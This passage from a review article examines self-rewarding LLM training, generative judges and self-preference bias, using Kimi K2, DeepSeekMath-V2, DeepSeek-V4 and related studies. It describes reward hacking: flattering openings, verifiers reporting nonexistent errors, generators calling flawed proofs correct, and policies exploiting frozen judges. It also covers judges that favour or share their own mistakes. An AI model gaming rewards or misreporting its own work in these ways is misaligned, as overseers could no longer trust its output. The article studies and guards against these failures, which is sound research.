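But the teacher clearly matters, since the average fell from 57.1 to 52.0 when the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques. A critique can also convey facts that the trained model lacks. In one published example, an answer about cell division wrongly says that mitosis produces eggs and sperm, and GPT-4o's critique explains that meiosis does. The model is trained on both the candidate answer and the correction, so each example may contain more useful information than GPT-4o's answer alone.

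Yubo Wang and colleagues could have tested this by training a model on critiques from a model no stronger than itself, but they did not. There is a hint in Yuan and colleagues' results, where the self-rewarding model's GSM8K score rose after it trained on judgements written by a copy of the same Llama 2. However, human rankings determined which of those judgements were kept.

Learning to write critiques did not make Qwen2.5-Math good at correcting itself. When the critique-trained model checked its solutions and tried again when it judged them wrong, it scored 77.9% on the MATH test, compared with 78.8% for answering directly at the same sampling temperature. It accepted wrong solutions and rejected right ones. Xiyao Wang and colleagues got a much better result from self-judging, but their model was trained to compare answers and had 128 to choose from.

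### What the controls separate

The two projects got different results from training a model to imitate a stronger model's written judgements. Xiyao Wang and colleagues also used supervised training on the same 40,000 pairs, with GPT's explanations restored. The resulting model averaged 52.8 on answering, slightly below the original Qwen model's 53.4, and versions trained on 113,000 examples scored 53.2 to 53.6. Imitation had no visible benefit in these tests, whereas in the other project, training on GPT-4o's critiques produced large gains in mathematics.

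Differences in the starting models and training data may explain this. Yubo Wang and colleagues started from pretrained models and trained them on critiques of problems much like those in the tests. Xiyao Wang and colleagues started from a model that could already follow instructions, and their data was mostly unlike the harder tests. A stronger teacher's critiques may therefore help when they cover relevant problems the model has not yet learned to solve.

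In LLaVA-Critic-R1's reinforcement learning, only the labels could convey the GPT teacher's judgments. A label with three possible values carries at most about 1.6 bits, so all 40,000 labels hold less than 8 kilobytes. The model therefore probably didn't learn many new facts from the labels, although they may have directed it towards better habits.

In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) did without the stronger judge. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to say whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, using labels from a program that compared each final answer with the known one. Half of the solutions came from the model itself and half from a smaller Xiaomi model. They then trained the model to solve problems in the usual way, with a verifiable reward.

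| Training | Mathematics (5 tests) | Other subjects (5 tests) | Tokens per mathematics answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 74.0 | 74.5 | 22,600 |
| Solving, 250 steps | 76.1 | 73.7 | 23,400 |
| Judging only, 145 steps | 75.9 | 77.8 | 22,400 |
| Judging, then solving, 250 steps in all | 79.8 | 78.1 | 14,800 |
| Judging and solving mixed, then solving | 79.7 | 75.0 | 16,400 |

Practice at judging alone improved mathematics about as much as practice at solving did, in fewer steps. It also helped in other subjects, where practice at solving did not, raising the IFEval score from 80.6 to 85.9. These results are hard to attribute to a stronger model's knowledge. They also count against the idea that any reinforcement learning would have the same effect, at least outside mathematics.

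Duo and colleagues conclude that training a model to judge answers to mathematics problems improves it more than training it to solve the same problems. Their results support this only for subjects other than mathematics, or when training on judging is followed by training on solving. Mixing the two kinds of training nearly matched this two-stage method in mathematics but scored about 3 points lower in other subjects.

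Duo and colleagues think the judge learns to recognise bad lines of reasoning early and abandon them. They point out that words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer during the solving stage and that answers became much shorter. Both are changes of style that could occur without the model getting better at detecting errors. The judging prompt also asked for a concise analysis, which may have encouraged brevity, although judging alone did not shorten the mathematics answers.

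### Missing controls

The format-only run in the LLaVA-Critic-R1 experiments was meant to measure how much of the gain came from learning to think before answering. The reasoning prompt raised the average by 0.3 points and the format training by another 0.3, leaving about 2.4 points for the preference reward. Format therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gain.

This control is weaker than it looks because once every answer in a GRPO group follows the format, all of them earn the same reward and the model learns nothing more. The format-only model may have stopped learning early, while the model with the preference reward kept learning. A fairer control would use the same pairs with shuffled labels. Duo and colleagues cite earlier research in which reinforcement learning improved models even with spurious rewards. If shuffled labels produced a similar gain in answering, learning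 to tell good answers from bad ones could not be the cause of the gain.

It is also hard to tell whether a judge is practising error detection or solving the problems itself. In Duo and colleagues' training, a judge could solve each problem and check whether its answer matched the one it was judging. The reward would then reinforce good solving as well as good judging. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a related problem with critics that advise another model and are rewarded when that model succeeds. On self-contained tasks such as mathematics, the critic can learn to write the whole solution for the other model to copy.

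Experimenters could test this by giving the judge the correct final answer during training, so that it doesn't have to solve the problem, and asking it to find the faulty step. They could also count how many critiques contain a complete solution. Neither project reports such a test. Xiyao Wang and colleagues attribute much of their gain to better visual perception, because comparing two descriptions of an image requires the model to examine the image closely. Making these comparisons also trains a skill used in answering, and only partly involves finding errors.

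Their training curves don't resolve the question either. Judging and answering improved together for about 200 steps. They take this as evidence that improving one improves the other, but a general benefit of reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern. The link weakened later in the run, and answering peaked at around step 350 before declining, possibly because the model had begun to overfit.

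### When judging practice did not help

In other experiments, answering did not improve. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons for SPARK, training on judging alone barely changed the model's average score in mathematics and science. Martin and Roger's classifiers, which gave one-token verdicts without reasons, did no better on ordinary tests than before. In Batjargal and Tomuro's experiment, repair exercises were associated with slightly worse results on new programming problems.

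Judging practice may improve a model's answers more when the model writes out its reasons, because this gives it practice in working through a problem. It gets almost no such practice from giving only a verdict.

Adding ordinary answers to the training data can also reduce the benefit. Yubo Wang and colleagues mixed their 50,000 critiques with 50,000 high-quality mathematics solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math's average score fell from 57.1 to 54.8. Training on the critiques first and the solutions afterwards lowered it to 51.6. Both scores were higher than the 49.7 from training on the solutions alone. For a developer who wants one model to do both jobs, the order and proportion of the data may matter as much as whether judging is included.

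Finished models that answer well don't always judge well. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) compares how well models answer questions about audio with how well they find errors in reasoning about it. Models that are better at one tend to be better at the other, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answers fairly well and judges poorly, while two small Gemma models judge competitively despite more moderate answers. These models differ in many ways besides judging practice, so the comparison can't establish what caused the differences.

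## Kimi K2 and DeepSeek models that supply their own reward

The models in the preceding experiments had at most about 70 billion parameters, and most were built to test a training method. Since 2025, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have reported using similar methods to train publicly available models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Training at that size is too expensive to repeat often, and the companies' technical reports rarely isolate the effect of a single step. The reports are therefore better evidence of which methods developers use than of how well those methods work.

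### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Moonshot trained K2 by reinforcement learning, with verifiable rewards for tasks such as mathematics and programming. For creative writing and open-ended questions, it used what the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls a self-critique rubric reward. K2 compared pairs of its own answers, guided by rubrics, which are written criteria for a good answer.

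K2 first learned to judge during supervised fine-tuning, from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. In the reinforcement learning stage, it wrote several answers to each prompt and ranked them by comparing pairs against rubrics. The core rubrics reward a clear and relevant answer, a natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. K2 sets the weight of each rubric unless Moonshot has made it mandatory.

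Another set, the prescriptive rubrics, forbids an answer from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why it is a good answer. For example, if two answers both say that ice floats because water expands as it freezes, but one also begins with "Great question!" and ends by saying that it has covered the topic fully, that one should lose. Both additions might impress a judge without helping the user, and Moonshot introduced these rubrics to prevent reward hacking.

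The K2 report leaves out how a ranking becomes a numerical reward. This matters because K2's training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The gap between two answers' rewards therefore affects how strongly the model changes, and a ranking alone doesn't determine that gap.

K2 supplied only part of its own reward. Moonshot trained a separate judge to find sentences that make factual claims the context doesn't support. For complex instructions, it combined program checks with a language model judge and added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed the instructions. It also cut off and penalised answers that exceeded a token limit for their type of task, which should limit the growth in answer length that Yuan and colleagues saw in self-rewarding.

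### Keeping the critic up to date

Moonshot kept training the critic during reinforcement learning, using K2's latest answers to prompts with verifiable rewards. This addresses the problem Lu and colleagues call competence mismatch. The report doesn't specify the loss or format of this training. In one plausible version, a rule marks two solutions to an equation as right and two as wrong, which gives the critic four pairs, each with a known winner.

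Moonshot expects this practice to also improve the critic's judgement of essays and advice. SPARK's score on RewardBench 2 rose after purely mathematical practice, which offers some support. But checking equations gives a critic no practice in choosing the better of two poems, so a bias about tone or style could remain.

It is also unclear whether K2 remains a single model throughout reinforcement learning. The Kimi K2 launch page describes a system in which "the model acts as its own critic". That fits the start of this training, because supervised fine-tuning had taught one network both to respond and to critique. Moonshot's researchers refer to a K2 actor and a K2 critic in the later stage, but don't specify whether updates to the critic also change the actor or go to a separate copy.

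Moonshot claims that the self-critique reward brought broad improvements, including in creative writing and in understanding what users want. K2 did perform well on such tasks, winning 85.0% of creative writing comparisons on a newer version of Arena-Hard, as judged by a language model. In July 2025, it also ranked fifth overall in a public arena after more than 3,000 blind votes. But these results reflect everything that went into K2. Moonshot tested a change to its optimizer by training two small models, one with the change and one without, but it reports no such comparison for the self-critique reward.

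### What the rubrics discourage

In an appendix, Moonshot's researchers warn that their rubrics "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. They attribute this to the prescriptive rules, which penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to the core rubrics, which reward a single, definite answer when the user asks for a recommendation.

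When someone asks whether to learn Spanish or Italian, the best answer may be one that explains what the choice depends on, but K2's critic would tend to favor an answer that picks one language. The researchers conclude that "the model may occasionally overstate certainty" and suggest that later rubrics could address uncertainty in more detail. Neither of the two prescriptive rubrics they print mentions hedging, so the published list is probably incomplete.

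"Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence" doesn't measure the size of this effect. Its tests for invented facts mostly check whether an answer agrees with a supplied document, so they wouldn't detect overconfident advice. The problem is also hard to correct through self-critique, because the rubrics require the critic to prefer confident answers and a more capable critic would apply them more consistently.

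### A verifier for proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write mathematical proofs and assess them. The method rewards the model for reporting its own mistakes. A rule can check a solution's final number, but faulty reasoning can still produce the right number, and a rule cannot check a proof written in ordinary language.

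They began with the judge, which they call the verifier. They collected 17,503 problems that require proofs, had an earlier DeepSeek model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The verifier learned through GRPO to list a proof's errors and then give a score. If $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $s'$ the verifier's, the reward for a correctly formatted analysis is

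$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

This reward has a loophole because it doesn't check the errors the verifier lists. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a case, a verifier that gives it 0.5 but reports a nonexistent algebra mistake still gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses too, and used the ratings to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed errors exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

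The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier produced both quality figures as well as the reward, so some of the rise may come from the analyses fitting its particular standards. Its judgments are still better grounded than those of the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, because it learned from human ratings and the meta-judge had none.

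### A reward for honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues next trained a proof generator, with the verifier as its reward model. When they asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the task. The generator writes a proof $Y$ and then an analysis $Z$ of that proof, which ends with a score $s'$. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$, the reward is

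$$R = R_{\text{format}}(Y,Z)\,\big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big),$$

$$R_Y = s, \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

The format term is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 if it doesn't. $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality rating of the self-analysis. The table gives the reward in six cases, with a quality rating of 1 for an accurate analysis and 0 for a misleading one.

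| Proof, according to the verifier | Generator's own score | Analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous (1) | 1 | Accurate | 1.00 |
| Rigorous (1) | 0 | Misleading | 0.76 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 0.5 | Accurate | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 1 | Misleading | 0.38 |
| Fatal flaw (0) | 0 | Accurate | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw (0) | 1 | Misleading | 0.00 |

For any given proof, the generator gets a higher reward if it describes the proof accurately. Admitting errors isn't enough to get a high reward, because a hopeless proof described accurately scores lower than a nearly correct proof falsely described as perfect. The second term may also help on hard problems, because the policy can still learn from differences between its self-analyses when every proof in a GRPO group scores 0.

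"Honest" here means in agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, the generator receives a reward of 1.00 for calling the proof rigorous and 0.76 for correctly scoring it 0. The reward would then train the generator to miss the same kinds of flaw.

### When the verifier and generator are separate

DeepSeekMath-V2 becomes a single model only at certain points in its training. Each round has these stages:

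| Stage | What trains | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier training | The verifier | Labelled proofs and the meta-verifier |
| Generator training | A copy of the verifier, which learns to write proofs | The verifier, now a separate network |
| Merging | One model, by imitating selected outputs | No reward |
| Next round | The merged model, as the new verifier | New labelled proofs |

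The merging stage, which Shao and colleagues call rejection fine-tuning, gives the next verifier both skills, and the next generator inherits them. But a separate set of weights scores the generator while it trains, so, unlike in URPO, updating the generator doesn't change its judge.

As the generator improved, the verifier needed labels for harder proofs. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier several times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check every error it reported. Suppose five analyses score a proof 1, two score it 0.5 and one scores it 0. If the procedure requires only one confirmation and the meta-verifier confirms the analysis that gave 0, the proof is labelled 0. If the meta-verifier rejects that analysis but confirms one that gave 0.5, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a mathematician. A proof is labelled 1 only if the meta-verifier rejects every reported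 error.

This procedure replaced human labels completely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

After training, the final generator both writes and checks proofs. On the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. According to the mathematicians who graded the results, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

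Because people graded these proofs, the results are good evidence that the model's judgements were useful for finding and repairing errors. They don't show that using one model as both verifier and generator was better than using two. Shao and colleagues report no run that kept the verifier and generator separate throughout, and none that trained the generator without the self-assessment term.

### DeepSeek-V4

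DeepSeek had already used a general model, V3, to give feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per judgement (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). To support this choice, the company reported that V3 scored 87.0 on RewardBench with a single verdict and 89.6 with six votes, while the best version of GPT-4o it tested scored 86.7.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (April 2025), DeepSeek's researchers present DeepSeek-GRM, a dedicated generative reward model with 27 billion parameters. On a test of detecting mistakes in answers, where guessing scores 50, it scored 72.2. A scalar reward model of the same size scored 69.3, and the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 65.8.

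DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8 on a test of recognising correct answers. Combining 32 votes raised the score only to 60.4, while showing the model a reference answer raised it to 91.6. A model that judges without outside help can average out random errors by judging repeatedly, but this doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

With *DeepSeek-V4*, the company returned to a shared model. For tasks that are hard to verify, "the actor network natively functions as the GRM", according to the report, meaning that the policy is also the generative reward model. DeepSeek also trained the model's judging with reinforcement learning, using data with rubrics, so that answering and judging improved together. DeepSeek doesn't specify the reward for a good judgement, whereas URPO's developers did for their method.

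The policy in question is not quite the released V4. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, and its account of the shared judge belongs to this stage. It then combined more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. The final model writes responses, and training brings its token probabilities closer to those of the specialists. If $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the loss is

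$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big).$$

This stage uses no scores from the model or any other source. If the distillation prompts included judging tasks, the released V4 could have inherited its specialists' ability to judge, but DeepSeek doesn't report whether they did.

DeepSeek chose distillation partly because mixing many areas in one reinforcement learning run often lowers performance. It evidently didn't expect mixing answering with judging to cause the same problem. Results from URPO and from Duo and colleagues suggest that this expectation is reasonable, but both projects used much smaller models.

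DeepSeek claims that the shared model gives "highly robust scoring" and needs few human annotations. It supports neither claim with an ablation, and its account of the method, unlike the V3 report, includes no score on a judging test. The closest evidence comes from open-ended writing in Chinese. Evaluators preferred V4-Pro to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7% to 34.1% on everyday tasks, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better than V4-Pro on the most demanding prompts. Comparisons with other companies' models can't show what V4 gained from judging itself. As with URPO, a more informative test would compare the changing judge with a frozen copy.

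The V4 report also describes a case where the model judges its own work but a separate program checks the final result. To produce formal proofs, the model first wrote informal solutions and kept those that passed its own verification. These guided an agent that wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Wrongly accepting an informal solution therefore wasted effort but could not get a false proof accepted.

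### Newer Kimi, GLM and Qwen models

Recent reports from other Chinese developers describe generative reward models without making clear whether the policy itself serves as the reward model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) presents its reward models as an extension of K2's self-critique. Moonshot used them for chat and for agents that write code, search, or produce documents and designs. They supplement verifiable rewards where those exist, and assess qualities such as level of detail and appearance. To make reward hacking harder, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics, so that an answer tailored to one might score badly on another.

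Moonshot doesn't say that these reward models are K2.5 itself. One judge was a different model, the older K2, which checked K2.5's answers to visual puzzles. The report includes a measured comparison for a method of shortening answers, which cut output by 25% to 30%, but not for the reward models. Kimi's July 2026 launch page for Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to K2.5, left the training details for a technical report.

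*GLM-5* (2026), on the Chinese company Zhipu AI's model, describes a mixture of fixed rules, reward models that score outcomes and generative reward models, but doesn't present the policy as one of them. The developers also added answers by human experts as examples of good style, because models trained only on model-written answers tend to become wordy and formulaic. A policy that judges itself could be especially prone to this, since it may not penalize its own habits.

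*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a more specialised model from Alibaba, which predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A language model judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the reward is the sum of the scores. For some tasks, a program checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25. The developers combined judge and program in a ratio of nine to one and found that even this small share of fixed rules limited reward hacking. They called the judge as a distributed service during training, which suggests that it is a separate model but doesn't rule out a copy of the model being trained.

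### Developers that keep a separate judge

The American chip company NVIDIA trains a dedicated judge for its Nemotron models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a far larger model than Nano, on human preferences and synthetic safety data. The judge reads a conversation and two answers, reasons about the answers' strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness, then ranks them. Its results on two public judging tests improved steadily during training.

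NVIDIA's stated reason is that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. This is a reason to prefer generative reward models to scalar ones, and it applies equally when the policy writes its own verdicts. NVIDIA doesn't argue that the judge and policy should have separate weights.

Its practice does show two advantages of keeping the judge separate from the policy. A small policy can learn from a much larger judge, and the same judge can serve more than one project. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the judge to compare every pair of answers to a prompt. This takes a lot of compute with a 235-billion-parameter model, since sixteen answers would need 120 comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also adjusted the rewards for length and gave a bonus for good, concise answers.

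The judge can be smaller than the policy, too. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, describes a judge with 8 billion parameters for a policy with hundreds of billions. The judge compares each answer with a reference and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is at least as good. Having a reference makes judging easier, as it did for DeepSeek-GRM. The paper calls this "self-judging" although the judge is a separate model, so the term alone is not evidence that a judge and policy share weights.

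Some developers train the judge before any policy learns from it, because a model of moderate size can't apply a complicated rubric reliably without training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), from the Chinese company Huawei, gives this reason for separating the stages. It takes its labels from several leading models, each of which applies the rubric to the same answer. The label for each criterion is the median of their scores, so scores of 0.5, 1 and 1 give a label of 1. Training rewards the judge for valid formatting and for matching these labels but doesn't check its written reasoning, a loophole that Shao and colleagues closed with their meta-verifier.

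Large projects can run ablations of their reward models. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun compared a generative reward model with and without a component called MetaRM. Over 200 training steps on an internal model, the version with MetaRM did better on every test, by 0.5% to 3%. These developers could also compare a shared judge with a separate one in a run of that length, but none reports having tried it.

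A smaller experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* supports training a model to judge, as Moonshot, DeepSeek and NVIDIA all do. It used a policy and a separate judge, each with 4 billion parameters. When the judge gave only its verdict, the policy's peak Elo rating was 476 with a chat model that had not been trained to judge and 961 with one that had. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the higher-rated policy would win about 94% of comparisons.

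The benefit did not always last. With a trained judge that reasoned before its verdict, the policy peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, slightly below the 542 of a policy with an untrained judge. The judge no longer changed, so the policy may have learned to exploit it, as happened with the frozen reward model in Hong and colleagues' experiment. A judge that keeps learning, like those in K2 and V4, might prevent this decline, but it could also drift along with the policy.

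## Self-preference and shared mistakes when a model judges itself

A policy that supplies its own reward, as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 partly do, may not judge its answers independently. It may favour its own answers (self-preference). Even without self-preference, it may approve a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering. Researchers have studied self-preference more, but shared mistakes are probably the bigger danger for a model that trains on its own scores.

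### Recognising its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets with human-written summaries, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarise them. Each model was then shown its own summary paired with one from another source. One prompt asked which summary the model had written, and another asked which it preferred. The score is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presenting the pair, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

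Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 scored 0.67 for self-recognition and 0.71 for self-preference on XSUM, and 0.75 and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. The other two models scored closer to 0.5. Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using 500 articles. They also fine-tuned versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5.

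| Training of GPT-3.5 | XSUM, recognition | XSUM, preference | CNN, recognition | CNN, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognising its summaries, XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognising its summaries, CNN | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Picking the longer summary, CNN | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Preference rose with recognition, even on the dataset that the training had not used. Llama 2 followed this pattern less consistently. After training on XSUM, its recognition and preference scores were both about 0.79 on one dataset but 0.45 and 0.49 on the other. Panickssery and colleagues took the results as initial evidence that recognition causes preference. Versions trained on unrelated tasks showed the same relationship, which suggested to them that fine-tuning itself had not created it.

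The last row of the table suggests another explanation. A model trained to pick the longer summary gave nearly the same score when asked which summary it had written as when asked which it preferred. It would do this if it had learned to pick the longer summary whatever the question. Martin and Roger saw the same failure in classifiers that kept answering the question they were trained on. GPT-3.5's score of 0.90 on both questions could have the same cause, with the model naming its own summary whichever question it was asked.

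Panickssery and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment without fine-tuning, where they labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it tended to prefer whichever summary was labelled as its own. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preferences barely changed on either dataset.

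### Familiar wording

A model might favour its own answers without recognising them, because it finds their wording familiar. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested this idea with conversations and human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases where they preferred its answer to another model's, but in only 42.5% of cases where they preferred the other answer. The paper measures self-preference as the difference between these two rates, and GPT-4's score of 0.520 was the highest of the eight models tested. Three models had negative scores, which means they underrated their own answers.

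Some of GPT-4's score may not be due to bias. People preferred its answer in 1,960 of 2,238 cases, so the other 278 probably include a larger share of close calls and careless votes, and any judge would agree with those less often.

To measure familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an answer of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

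An answer's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. Four of the six models whose perplexity could be measured favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. They did so about equally for their own answers and for other models' answers, which suggests that familiarity matters rather than authorship. GPT-4 had the strongest bias, but its cause remained untested because OpenAI didn't provide the necessary probabilities. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that an answer's style and the judge's own post-training data influence self-preference.

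The difference between authorship and familiarity matters for self-rewarding, because a policy that grades a group of its own answers wrote all of them. If it gives each answer the same bonus for being its own, the bonus cancels out in GRPO and leaves DPO's pairs unchanged. Ordinary self-preference can therefore distort a comparison with another model's answers but has little effect within such a group.

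A preference for familiar wording doesn't cancel in this way, because some of a policy's answers are more typical of it than others. If the judge scores the typical answers higher, training makes them more likely. When the judge and the policy share weights, the same update also makes these answers more familiar to the judge, which could strengthen the preference in the next round. This feedback follows from how the methods work, but Wataoka and colleagues tested fixed models and did not measure it.

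### Deserved and undeserved preference

A model that prefers its own answer may be right. To separate justified preference from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with known answers: mathematics problems from MATH500, questions from MMLU and programming problems from MBPP+. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders and choosing without writing reasons.

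The table shows four of the judges and counts only cases where one of the two answers was correct. "Deserved" is how often a judge's own answer was correct when the judge chose it. "Undeserved" is how often the judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other was right.

| Judge | MATH500, deserved | MATH500, undeserved | MMLU, deserved | MMLU, undeserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
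| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 29.5% | 61.2% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 34.3% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% | 56.9% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 86.2% | 84.1% | 73.5% |

When the larger models chose their own answers, they were usually right. But when their answers were wrong, they were more likely than the smaller models to prefer them anyway. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues describe this as overconfidence that grows with ability. The MATH500 figures for the strongest models are based on few cases, because these models got few problems wrong.

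Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge choosing its own wrong answer over a correct one doesn't prove self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. To control for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

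| Judge and test | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Probability of choosing another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The last row uses the summarisation task from Panickssery and colleagues' study, with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were worse. GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries less often than those of other models, the reverse of self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons from four earlier lines of research, Roytburg and colleagues found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. This excess was concentrated in particular models and tasks, especially the larger Qwen and Llama models on MMLU. The paper is from 2026, but most of the judges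 it tested date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures may not hold for current models.

The control matters more for explaining self-preference than for assessing its harm to training. If a judge approves its own wrong answer because it can't recognize the error, training reinforces the mistake just as it would if the judge favored the answer for being its own. The part of self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues subtract is therefore a large part of the risk in training a self-rewarding model.

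### Sharing the mistake

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared judging with solving directly in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This gave 350 pairs of GPT-4o's answers, each with one right and one wrong. They then had several models solve the questions and, separately, judge the pairs. The table shows the percentages correct for three of these models.

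| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, mathematics | Judging, mathematics | Solving, code | Judging, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

A fourth model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 57.7 for solving and 56.9 for judging. The four models rank in the same order on both tasks. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues also found that models that were better at solving tended to be better at judging, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across their eleven models. For training, this means that better policies tend to be better judges, but also that a policy's judgement is likely to be weakest on the questions it gets wrong.

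The link between solving and judging is weaker within individual subjects. All four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, but better at writing code than at judging it. The mathematics and coding sections have only 56 and 42 pairs, respectively, but the gaps are large. A policy's judgments of its own programs may therefore be less reliable than its programming ability suggests.

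Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This let them compare how two models judged their own answers and each other's.

| Judge | Answers by GPT-4o | Answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude judged GPT-4o's answers more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 7.7 points, and GPT-4o judged Claude's answers more accurately than Claude did, by 9.1 points. Self-preference in the usual sense can't explain this, because the same model wrote both answers in each pair. A more likely reason is that Claude had trouble recognising the kinds of mistakes it makes.

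The researchers increased the effect by keeping only questions on which the author's own answers varied. But a self-rewarding policy also learns mainly from such questions, because the judge has nothing useful to distinguish when all the policy's answers to a prompt are equally good.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers to multiple-choice questions are, allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected by chance, the similarity is

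$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

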